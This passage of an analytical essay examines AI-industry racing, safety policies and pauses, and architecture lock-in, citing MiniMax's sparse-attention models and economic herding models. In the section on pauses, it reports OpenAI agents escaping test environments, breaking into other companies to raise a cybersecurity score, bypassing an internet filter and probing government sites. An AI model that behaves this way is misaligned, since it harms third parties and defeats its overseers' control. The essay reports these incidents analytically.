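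The top of that range includes every repeat, though scientists would surely have done some of them anyway. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of having a rough structure sooner. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill says society is probably happy to bear the cost in some ways. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a rushed AI system that caused a catastrophe, because there might be no chance to repeat the work.

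Scientists also race harder than the prize justifies. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), reports a survey of 822 structural biologists. On average, they estimated a 27% chance that a competitor would publish first after they had submitted a paper, when the true figure was about 3%. They expected the beaten paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, but it gets 21% fewer. The loser receives 44% of the two papers' combined citations, which is far from winner-takes-all.

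AI developers might be overestimating the harm of losing a race too. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each led and lost the lead within about a year, and none of them has dropped out as a result. A developer that realised this might be willing to go slower. However, we can't check developers' fears the way Hill and Stein checked scientists' fears, against 1,611 past races, because there have been no past races to AGI.

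### Testing times and safety policies

AI developers do not publish a standard quality score with each model, so outsiders have to judge how careful they are from press reports, company policies and the companies' actions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities. It had previously allowed months, and some testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

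The report fits the pattern in biology, where competition mainly made people work faster. But time alone is a poor measure of care. The structural-genomics groups spent about seven months on a structure after collecting their data, compared with 20 months for other scientists, and still produced better structures on average. This was partly because their proteins were simpler and they rarely stopped to write a paper. OpenAI's explanation could likewise be true. However, testers need time to find some dangers, and automated tests detect only problems that somebody has thought to test for.

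Company policies give clearer evidence that rivals matter. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. A safety advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders, who also feel the pressure to compete, can reject them and decide how much safety is enough. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

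OpenAI said when it published that version that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make one only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar provision.

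There is some logic to relaxing safeguards after a rival has released a model without them. Suppose a rival's unprotected model has already created a 10% chance of a serious attack, and a second unprotected model would raise it to 11%. The second developer's safeguards prevent only one percentage point of risk, and it may lose many customers by keeping them. But every developer after the first can make the same argument. The policy resembles the behavior of players in the experiment, who were more likely to be unsafe after their rival had been. However, a clause that allows a company to relax its safeguards doesn't show that it has done so, and a public announcement would at least let others object.

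Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment, made in 2023, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

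The most direct evidence that competition weakens safety policies is that Anthropic, a leading developer, gave up a safety commitment and named its rivals as the reason. But companies have an interest in blaming rivals for decisions that also save them money. A company's behaviour can also differ from its policy, and Anthropic acted more cautiously later in the year than its new policy required.

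OpenAI has also changed its rules, but seems to have done so mainly because of the danger its models posed. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and published a second document explaining how it complied with new laws in California and the European Union. By August it was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that could hack on their own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards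 in a 186-page report. Anthropic did not slow down as OpenAI did, which suggests that developers do not simply copy each other's caution.

### Developers that slowed down alone

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories say that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down by itself. They know the industry well, but this belief is also convenient for people who keep working at full speed.

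The claim could mean that a developer would lose too much by slowing down, or that it would achieve too little by doing so. Events in 2026 are relevant to each interpretation in different ways.

In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training. In September, it paused the training and evaluation of its newest models after an agent working on a search task got past a weak internet filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the escape had happened.

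Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a leading developer can stop training without waiting for its rivals to do the same, at least for that long. The pause did OpenAI little harm. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running, so it did not have to turn customers away, and in November it still had the second-ranked model on Artificial Analysis' index. In Gan's model of the race, falling 11 days behind two equal rivals would reduce a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize by less than one percentage point.

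OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems and were probing government websites in ways nobody had asked for, and another uncontrolled escape could have brought lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A developer that pauses after its own accident is responding to a danger to itself, as in the experiment, so the pause is weak evidence about whether it would slow down to protect other people.

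Anthropic's delay is a better test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It did so to improve security and alignment (making sure a model does what its developers intend), and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

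A six-week delay is a larger sacrifice than 11 days and, by the same calculation from Gan's model, would reduce the chance of winning by about two percentage points. Anthropic could accept this more easily than most developers because it had the top-ranked model and, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, could give up part of its lead for safety. A developer in third or fourth place might decide differently, and none of them has announced a similar delay on its own initiative. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research, so it kept improving its methods.

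The delay will probably do little to slow AI as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, even though Anthropic would give up at least 42 days of pretraining. A small effect is plausible because other developers keep training and Anthropic keeps experimenting. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its own next model safer.

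The evidence therefore indicates that a developer can survive slowing down alone for a few weeks, but that slowing down alone achieves little. Nobody has tested a pause of six months or a year. A company that has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, as Anthropic has, might find it very hard to survive one.

American officials apply the same argument to countries. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the United States can't pause because China won't. President Trump also rejected "putting on brakes" and told reporters that the United States was leading China by a lot. If Trump is right about the lead, Bessent's argument is weaker, because a country that is far ahead can slow down for a while and stay ahead.

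### Slowing down together

If one developer's restraint achieves so little, developers that want to reduce the danger need to slow down together. Structural biologists once had an informal agreement of this kind, according to Hill and Stein. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams would usually let it finish the structure without competing. This removed the reason to rush at the stage where care mattered most. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

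There are few leading AI developers, which should help, and several of their leaders say they want to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped word the employees' petition. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Some employees doubt that their companies mean it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving AI.

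A company's lobbying shows what it wants better than its speeches do. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Compulsory audits also apply to competitors, so a company that would be more careful if it didn't fear its rivals should welcome them. OpenAI might have had other objections, such as the cost or rules that differ between states. Even so, its opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that only competition stops it from being more careful.

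The White House Accord of September 2026 is the closest thing American developers have to a common rule. It includes audits but doesn't limit the pace of development. The audits could still help indirectly if they make it harder for a company to get ahead in secret, since Fudenberg and Koh identify secret advances as an obstacle to holding back.

A direct agreement among AI developers to slow down could be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then get less or pay more. An agreement to delay better models looks similar, even if its purpose is safety. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

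The suit is only an allegation, and companies do not break the law merely by making similar decisions independently. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay did not need anyone else's consent. But the threat of such suits discourages companies from discussing promises to hold back if the others do, and restraint depends on such promises to be effective. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but said that guidance from regulators would be welcome.

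Guidance could make it legally safe for companies to share test results or report incidents to each other. It would be less useful for agreeing on a limit to how fast they develop AI, which is closer to what the law forbids. Governments could avoid this problem by setting the limit themselves, since companies would then not need to agree on one.

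## Why a developer in a race stays with one architecture

A developer may keep an architecture because it is the best one available, because its rivals use it, or because its investors want it to. Even a developer that ignores its rivals and investors may keep its architecture because switching would cost too much. Economists call this lock-in, where people stay with a technology because past adoption has made it cheaper to use, even if another might have been better.

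### Increasing returns

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur showed how lock-in can happen without anyone making a mistake. He considered technologies with increasing returns, which become more valuable to the next adopter each time someone adopts them, for example because early users find faults that engineers then fix.

Suppose design A is worth 10 to a developer, plus 1 for every developer that has already adopted it. Design B is worth 12, plus 1 for each of its own earlier adopters. If both are available from the start, the first developer chooses B and so does everyone else. But if three developers adopt A before B exists, the fourth gets 13 from A and only 12 from B, so it chooses A and widens A's lead. Once A leads by more than two adopters, every newcomer chooses it. After 100 adoptions of A, the next developer gets 110, although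 it would have got 112 from B if the first 100 had chosen B.

A small subsidy could save B early on, but the amount needed grows with A's lead. When A leads by three, paying a newcomer slightly more than 1 is enough to make it choose B, but at a lead of 100 the payment has to be more than 98.

A can also win without a head start. In Arthur's main model, two kinds of adopters with different needs arrive in random order. Suppose half of all developers get a payoff of 12 from A and 10 from B, before counting the benefit from earlier adopters, and the other half get the reverse. Each developer takes its favourite until one design leads by three, and from then on everyone takes the leader. On average this happens after only nine adoptions, and the two designs are equally likely to win. Someone who knew every developer's preferences but not the order in which they would choose could not predict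 the winner.

Arthur therefore warns historians against assuming that the winning technology was the better one. Petrol cars gained a decisive lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel.

Unlike Arthur's adopters, who choose once and keep what they chose, an AI developer can choose again with every new model. Returns may also stop increasing. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of experience level off, and that some technologies become more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does because the best dam sites are used first. Full attention may both improve and become more expensive as it spreads, because more users bring better software but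 also compete for the chips and memory it uses heavily on long texts.

### The hardware lottery

A popular AI design is cheap to use largely because existing hardware and software already suit it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

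The available hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, in 1963 and reinvented it twice by 1988. But neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were poor at this because they had to fetch data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics chips, designed for games and films, could do many of these multiplications at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

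Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, which suited systems of hand-written logical rules but were cumbersome for building neural networks.

Hooker expected specialised chips to make unusual ideas even harder to pursue. In 2020 a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, and it paid off only if people would use it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimised for models that already had customers. Hooker gives the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects, as an example of an idea that lost out. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that researchers use for other neural networks.

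She admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks might have been a great advance on better-suited chips, or they might have worked poorly on any chip. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. The same uncertainty applies to this warning. The transformer's parallel processing suited the chips of its time unusually well.

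### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax went back to full attention and later moved away from it again, and has explained both decisions. Its early models, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, combined full attention with linear attention, which keeps only a running summary of the text. M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in all 62 layers. M3 replaced most of that with sparse attention in June 2026.

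Users asked why MiniMax had gone back to full attention for M2. Haohai Sun, who led its pretraining, replied that efficient attention is worth having only because compute is limited, and that no version had yet definitively beaten full attention in a working product. Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the early hybrids had seemed to lose no quality, since they matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, which covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long documents. When MiniMax built a larger version, it found clear weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several pieces of information. For instance, to work out how much a subsidiary's owner owes, a model might have to find the owner's name on one page of a contract and its debts on another.

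The benchmarks had missed this weakness. MiniMax then devised its own tests for it and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But Sun said that discovering the real problems is "often far harder than solving them." The team could not tell whether its tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

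Testing whether another architecture is better is expensive. Some problems appear only in large models, so an experiment on a small one can miss them. Hard tasks also require many attempts to distinguish a real difference from chance. If one model solves 50% of tasks and another 60%, about 400 attempts by each give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the second model solves 52%, each needs about 10,000 attempts. When each attempt takes hours, a single comparison uses a lot of compute. Sun adds that developers change their training data constantly, so a result from last month's data might be reversed on this month's.

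The other obstacles were in the software. Linear attention should become cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but many versions were memory-bound, which means that the chip spent much of its time waiting for data instead of calculating. Three standard ways of making a model cheaper to run were also harder to combine with linear attention:

- **Low precision** means storing numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. Linear attention was much more sensitive to the loss of digits. It updates one running summary again and again, so small rounding errors can build up. MiniMax had run into serious precision problems when it trained M1 by reinforcement learning.
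- **Prefix caching** means keeping the results of processing text that will come up again, such as the earlier part of a conversation. With full attention, a developer stores the keys and values of each token and can reuse them up to any point. A running summary covers everything so far, so the developer has to save separate copies at the points where a later request might resume.
- **Speculative decoding** means letting a small, fast component guess the next few tokens and having the main model check them all at once. If a guess is wrong, a model with full attention discards the keys and values for that token. A model with linear attention has to go back to an earlier copy of its summary.

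Sun thought all three problems could be solved. Full attention was therefore ahead partly because engineers had already spent years on it, as in Arthur's model, and partly because the early hybrids reasoned less well.

### What MiniMax measured

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on M2, gives results for another alternative, sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of tokens just before it. MiniMax took models with full attention, switched some of the attention to sliding windows, and continued pretraining them on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried several mixtures. These scores compare full attention with one of them:

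| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| **Mathematics** | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| **Finding the commonest words, 32,000 tokens** | 99 | 99 |
| **Finding the commonest words, 128,000 tokens** | 90 | 72 |
| **Retrieving several items, 128,000 tokens** | 99 | 93 |
| **Translating into a language explained in the prompt** | 44.8 | 27.2 |

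A developer that ran only the first three tests would have concluded that the cheaper hybrid design was no worse than full attention. After further training on example answers, the hybrid also did worse on most tasks that require a long series of actions. It solved 50.2% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 54.7% for full attention, and scored 21 against 32.5 on a simulated telecoms help desk. But it scored higher on a simulated shop's help desk, at 67.5 against 62.3.

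These results do not show how well sliding windows work in a model that has them from the start. Sun says some parts of a model learn early in pretraining to look up information anywhere in the text, and later training hardly changes them. The team could have kept full attention for those parts alone, but found it nearly impossible to identify them all. Some of the loss in the table may therefore come from switching a model halfway through its training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS also uses sliding windows. Sun says its structure surprised the team, which had run its own trials before OpenAI published the model.

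### How M3 got round the obstacles

M3's design, MiniMax Sparse Attention, keeps the keys and values of every token but uses only a few of them at a time. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. First, a small component called the index scores all the earlier tokens for relevance to the current one. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and ranks each block by its highest-scoring token. Then the model applies ordinary attention to the best 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. Each token attends to at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. Different parts of the attention layer can select different blocks.

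Training a model to choose blocks is hard, because a block is either included or left out, and the usual training procedure needs quantities that it can adjust gradually. Lai and colleagues instead train the index to match the attention weights computed by the main part of the model. The model uses full attention for the first 40 billion tokens while the index learns. Without this warm-up, the index would choose blocks almost at random, and the rest of the model would learn from irrelevant text.

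At about a million tokens, the design needs 28.4 times less computation for attention than full attention does. Only its second step is sub-quadratic, meaning that the computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length, although VentureBeat applied the term to the whole design. The index still compares every token with every earlier one. By Lai and colleagues' formulas, the index accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the design's attention computation at about a million tokens, and the saving cannot exceed about 32-fold at any length.

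To check the quality, Lai and colleagues trained three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, another used sparse attention almost from the start, and the third switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Switched to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
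| **Varied hard reasoning** | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| **School mathematics** | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| **Short programming tasks** | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| **Retrieval, 32,000 tokens** | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The version that was sparse from the start did about as well as full attention overall, and better on many tests of images and video. The switched version lost a few points in mathematics and programming. After more training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on a set of tests at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. It was 2.1 points worse than full attention at finding and ranking relevant passages, and Lai and colleagues say a gap in retrieval remains. Still, switching halfway lowered scores far less with this design than MiniMax had reported for sliding windows. One likely reason is that the index can choose a block from anywhere in the text, so the parts of the model that look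 up distant information can still do so.

These tests cannot rule out a weakness that appears only at scale, which MiniMax had encountered before. M2 trained on nearly ten times as many tokens, and M3 has about 428 billion parameters. Lai and colleagues also compared the designs only in pretraining and left reinforcement learning for later work. MiniMax had to build M3 without being certain that the result would hold.

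The gain in speed was large enough to justify some risk. On an Nvidia H800 chip, with a million tokens, sparse attention processed the prompt 14.2 times as fast as full attention and generated the answer 7.6 times as fast. These gains are smaller than the 28.4-fold saving in computation because choosing and gathering the blocks takes time. When MiniMax launched M3, it compared the model with M2 instead, and reported that M3 was more than 9 times as fast at processing prompts and 15 times as fast at generating answers. It also said that M3 needed a twentieth of M2's computation per token at a length of a million tokens, although M3 uses more than twice as many parameters for each token. M2 could not have handled a text that long, since its context window was 192,000 tokens.

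M3 mostly avoided the software obstacles. It has no running summary, so prefix caching works much as it does with full attention, and there is no summary in which rounding errors could build up. Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention partly so that they could reuse existing software and hardware, a fit that helps an idea succeed in what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. They use large blocks because chips handle regular chunks of data much more efficiently than scattered tokens, and tests showed that blocks of 128 tokens worked about as well as 32.

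Arthur's model can allow for this if adopters of one design also benefit users of the other. Suppose 30 developers have adopted A, and a newcomer would get 40 from A and 12 from B. If B could use almost everything that engineers had built for A, each of A's adopters might add 0.95 to the value of B. The newcomer would then get 40.5 from B and would choose it, even though nobody had yet adopted B. A compatible rival therefore needs only a small advantage to displace the leader. Without that compatibility, B would have to be worth 28 more to match A.

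### Which costs come from racing

A developer with no rivals would have faced nearly all of the difficulties that Sun describes. Linear attention would still have been worse at multi-hop reasoning, the benchmarks would still have failed to show this weakness, and a large experiment would have cost as much. Sun does not mention rivals' release dates or a deadline among the reasons for M2's design. A company defending an unpopular choice might prefer to give technical reasons, but the measurements in the M2 report support Sun's.

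A developer in a race loses more from a failed trial than a monopolist does. Suppose that trying a new design costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of working, in which case it saves $40 million. A monopolist expects to gain $6 million ($16 million − $10 million), so it tries the design. A developer in a race also loses customers if the trial fails, because its next model is late. If that loss is $15 million, the 60% chance of failure lowers the expected gain by $9 million. The developer expects to lose $3 million, so it keeps the old design.

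But a race can also make success more valuable. If the cheaper design would let the developer undercut its rivals and win customers worth another 20, it expects to gain 5 from trying, even after accounting for the delay. Whether racing discourages a change of architecture depends on whether a delay would lose more business than a cheaper model would attract. The delay probably matters more for a design that takes years to perfect, because the developer might release several outdated models in the meantime. A developer can reduce this risk by testing the new design on a smaller model while the main one goes ahead as planned, as MiniMax did with sparse attention.

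Competitors also learn from each other's trials. MiniMax published the program that runs its sparse attention, and Lai and colleagues expect the method to transfer easily to most leading open models. MiniMax paid for the experiments, but its rivals can use the results, so every developer has a reason to let another go first. In Arthur's account, adopters likewise cannot charge those who later benefit from their exploration. A monopolist would keep the whole benefit, so it might explore more.

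On the other hand, MiniMax could study earlier sparse designs from DeepSeek and others, and it adapted its program from the widely used FlashAttention software. Tan and colleagues also list sparse designs for the Qwen and LongCat models. Several developers working separately are likely to try more designs in total than a monopolist would, even if competition leads each of them to try fewer.

Scarce compute gives developers a reason to change architecture. The race makes compute scarcer because developers bid against each other for chips, and Chinese developers also cannot buy enough of the best ones. When it launched M4 in December 2026, MiniMax said that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip, had been one of the main limits on its work. Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons, but the model still has to store the keys and values of every token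 in case it needs them later. For the test model Lai and colleagues used, the keys and values for a million tokens would take up about 84 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

M4 uses a new version of sparse attention in all 68 layers and needs a quarter as much of this storage per token as the previous version. While generating text, it keeps most of the stored data on ordinary solid-state drives and only the most frequently used blocks in fast memory. The model predicts which blocks it will need and fetches them while computing the previous layer. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that the design can run on several kinds of chip, including Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

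According to MiniMax, M4 on the Huawei chip produces three times as much text at a given speed as a rival model, Kimi K3.1, on Nvidia's GB300, even though the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. The comparison does not separate the effect of the chip from that of the model, and MiniMax took the Kimi figures from another firm. But it suggests that the hardware lottery can favor different architectures in different places. A developer with plenty of fast memory has less to gain from a design like M4's, so restrictions on chip supply may lead Chinese developers to explore architectures that their American rivals would ignore.

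### How firm the lock-in is

MiniMax left full attention about eight months after returning to it, so whatever held it there was weak. The race was intense at both times, so it cannot explain why the two decisions differed. By the second decision, MiniMax had a better sparse design and software that made it fast, and it wanted its models to handle much longer texts. Sun had predicted in the article on M2 that efficient attention would become more attractive as texts grew longer and chips improved more slowly. This suggests that MiniMax had kept full attention because it was waiting for a good enough alternative, rather than because it could no longer change.

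MiniMax is only one company, and not one of the leaders. A developer with far more users might find changing architecture riskier, although it could also fund more experiments.

The case is also weak evidence of how hard it would be for developers to leave the wider language-model recipe, which M3 and M4 still follow. Sparse attention was easy to adopt because it required few other changes. A developer that replaced token-by-token generation with text diffusion could not keep using speculative decoding or prefix caching in their present form, and would have to redo much of its reinforcement learning. Its position would be closer to that of the newcomer who gets 12 from B and 40 from A, so it might not switch even to a considerably better design.

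## Herding, and how it differs from agreeing on the best method

Developers can end up with the same design even without lock-in. Ten companies might each test the alternatives and find that the same one works best. Or most of them might skip the tests and trust that the first few companies did theirs. Their managers might privately prefer another design but fear being the only ones to fail with it. Or all ten might know that two designs are worth pursuing and still pursue the one with the larger potential reward.

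Ten companies using one design look the same to an outsider, whatever their reasons for choosing it. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, count an investor as herding only if she would have chosen differently without knowing what others chose. When people with the same problem and the same information reach the same answer, they call it "spurious" herding, which is efficient. By this definition, companies are herding if they copy early movers because they trust their judgment, or if their researchers follow colleagues to avoid standing out. Companies that choose a design for its larger potential reward aren't herding, since each would prefer that the others not choose it.

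### How a few early choices mislead everyone

In an informational cascade, it makes sense for people to copy those before them whatever their own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one private piece of evidence and can see what earlier people did, but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

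Suppose the thing being adopted is good and each person's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first person follows her own evidence, so the second can infer it from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. Both adopt if both have evidence in favour (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or if only the first does and the coin favours adoption (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105).

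| First two people | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Both adopt (correct cascade)** | 0.49 + 0.105 | 0.595 |
| **Both reject (wrong cascade)** | 0.09 + 0.105 | 0.195 |
| **They differ (no cascade)** | 0.105 + 0.105 | 0.21 |

A third person who sees two others adopt something will adopt it too, even if her own evidence is against it. The first adopter must have had evidence in its favor and the second probably did, so she still thinks there is a 57% chance that it is good. The fourth person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have adopted it whatever her own evidence. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position she was in.

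If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun falls to about 4% after four people and 0.04% after ten. In the long run, about a quarter of cascades are wrong (0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195)).

That is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of people who ignore each other. If eleven people shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong 8% of the time. In a cascade, most of the evidence stays private, and the outcome depends heavily on the order in which people decide. If the first two people have favorable evidence and the next two have unfavorable evidence, everyone adopts, but if the same four people decide in the reverse order, everyone rejects.

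Someone who acted on her own evidence would give later people better information, but she would probably be making a mistake herself. Bikhchandani and Sharma show that people who cared about others as much as themselves would sometimes do so anyway. An AI developer has even less reason to do this than most people, because its rivals would benefit.

Cascades are also fragile, because the thousandth adopter has no more information than the third. If somebody publishes an unfavourable test that is as reliable as one person's private evidence, the shared estimate that the method is good falls from 75% to 57%, and the next person whose private evidence is unfavourable will reject it. With lock-in, by contrast, every further adopter makes the technology harder to displace.

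The basic herding model assumes a yes-or-no choice at a fixed price. People who can decide how much to invest reveal more of what they know, and in a stock market a rising price puts off buyers whose own evidence is bad. Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds can survive both changes if investors can choose when to act. The price objection has little force for AI architectures, because a popular design usually becomes cheaper to use.

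Cascades can also involve whole industries. In *Herding through booms and busts*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) model an economy in which investors judge a new technology of unknown quality partly by watching each other invest. If the technology is unproductive, their herding can produce a boom and then a bust.

### Failing in company

People in a cascade want to make the right choice. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) instead describes managers who want to look competent and may therefore copy others and ignore good private information.

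Suppose half of all managers are able and nobody knows which half, including the managers. An able manager's evidence about an investment is right 80% of the time, and two able managers always see the same evidence because they are looking at the same facts. The other managers' evidence is no better than a coin toss. The investment has an even chance of succeeding. One manager has invested, and a second has evidence against investing. If employers assume that both managers act on their own evidence, they will later put the chance that the second is able at:

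| | Investment succeeds | Investment fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Second manager invests too** | 65% | 46% |
| **Second manager stays out** | 13% | 53% |

The two managers' evidence cancels out, so success is still as likely as failure. The second manager can expect an average rating of about 56% if he invests and 33% if he stays out, so he invests. Making a mistake that the other manager avoided would make him look incompetent, while a shared mistake does him little harm because the same facts could have misled two able managers. Employers may realise that he would copy the first manager regardless of his own evidence, but then they learn nothing about him from his choice, which suits a manager who doubts his own ability.

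Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that in general it does not. A manager who wants to look right will choose the option more likely to work, even if the less likely one would pay much more.

For example, a new architecture might have a 40% chance of working, gaining the company $30 million if it does and losing $10 million if it doesn't. One manager has evidence against it and turns it down. A second manager has evidence for it, but this cancels out the first manager's evidence, so the chance is still 40%. An owner would try the architecture, because the average gain is $6 million. A manager who cares only about being right would turn it down, because that will prove correct 60% of the time. Reputational herding can therefore occur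 where a cascade would not, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a cascade can also occur where reputational herding would not.

In both models, employers eventually learn how an investment would have turned out, even if the manager rejected it. AI companies rarely learn how an untried architecture would have performed at full size, so a research manager who rejects a good one is even less likely to be blamed than a manager in the models.

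### Crowding into the biggest prize

Researchers can crowd into one area even if they know exactly what every area is worth and don't care how they look to others. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) attributes this to researchers taking potential rewards from each other.

Suppose two researchers can each work on one of two problems, worth 100 and 60 to whoever solves them first. A researcher has a 50% chance of solving a problem alone, and two working separately on the same problem have a 75% chance between them. If both work on the bigger problem, each can expect 37.5, for a total of 75. If one moves to the smaller problem, the total rises to 80, but he can expect only 30, so neither moves. The second researcher on the bigger problem adds 25 to the total expected from it but can expect 37.5 for himself, and the other 12.5 comes out of his colleague's expected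 winnings.

In a calculation with many problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best allocation of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. They think the losses could be far larger over time. When someone solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to start again on another. Competitors also rush to solve the best problems immediately, whereas a planner would be willing to leave some for later. Patents don't help, because they reward whoever solves a problem without giving anyone ownership of it beforehand.

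The model is about choosing between different problems, rather than between ways of solving the same one. It fits a choice between improving chatbots and developing robots better than a choice between two architectures for a chatbot. The result also depends on researchers duplicating each other's work or using up resources when they switch problems. Without either, it could be best to put everyone on the most valuable problem until somebody solved it, then move them all to the next.

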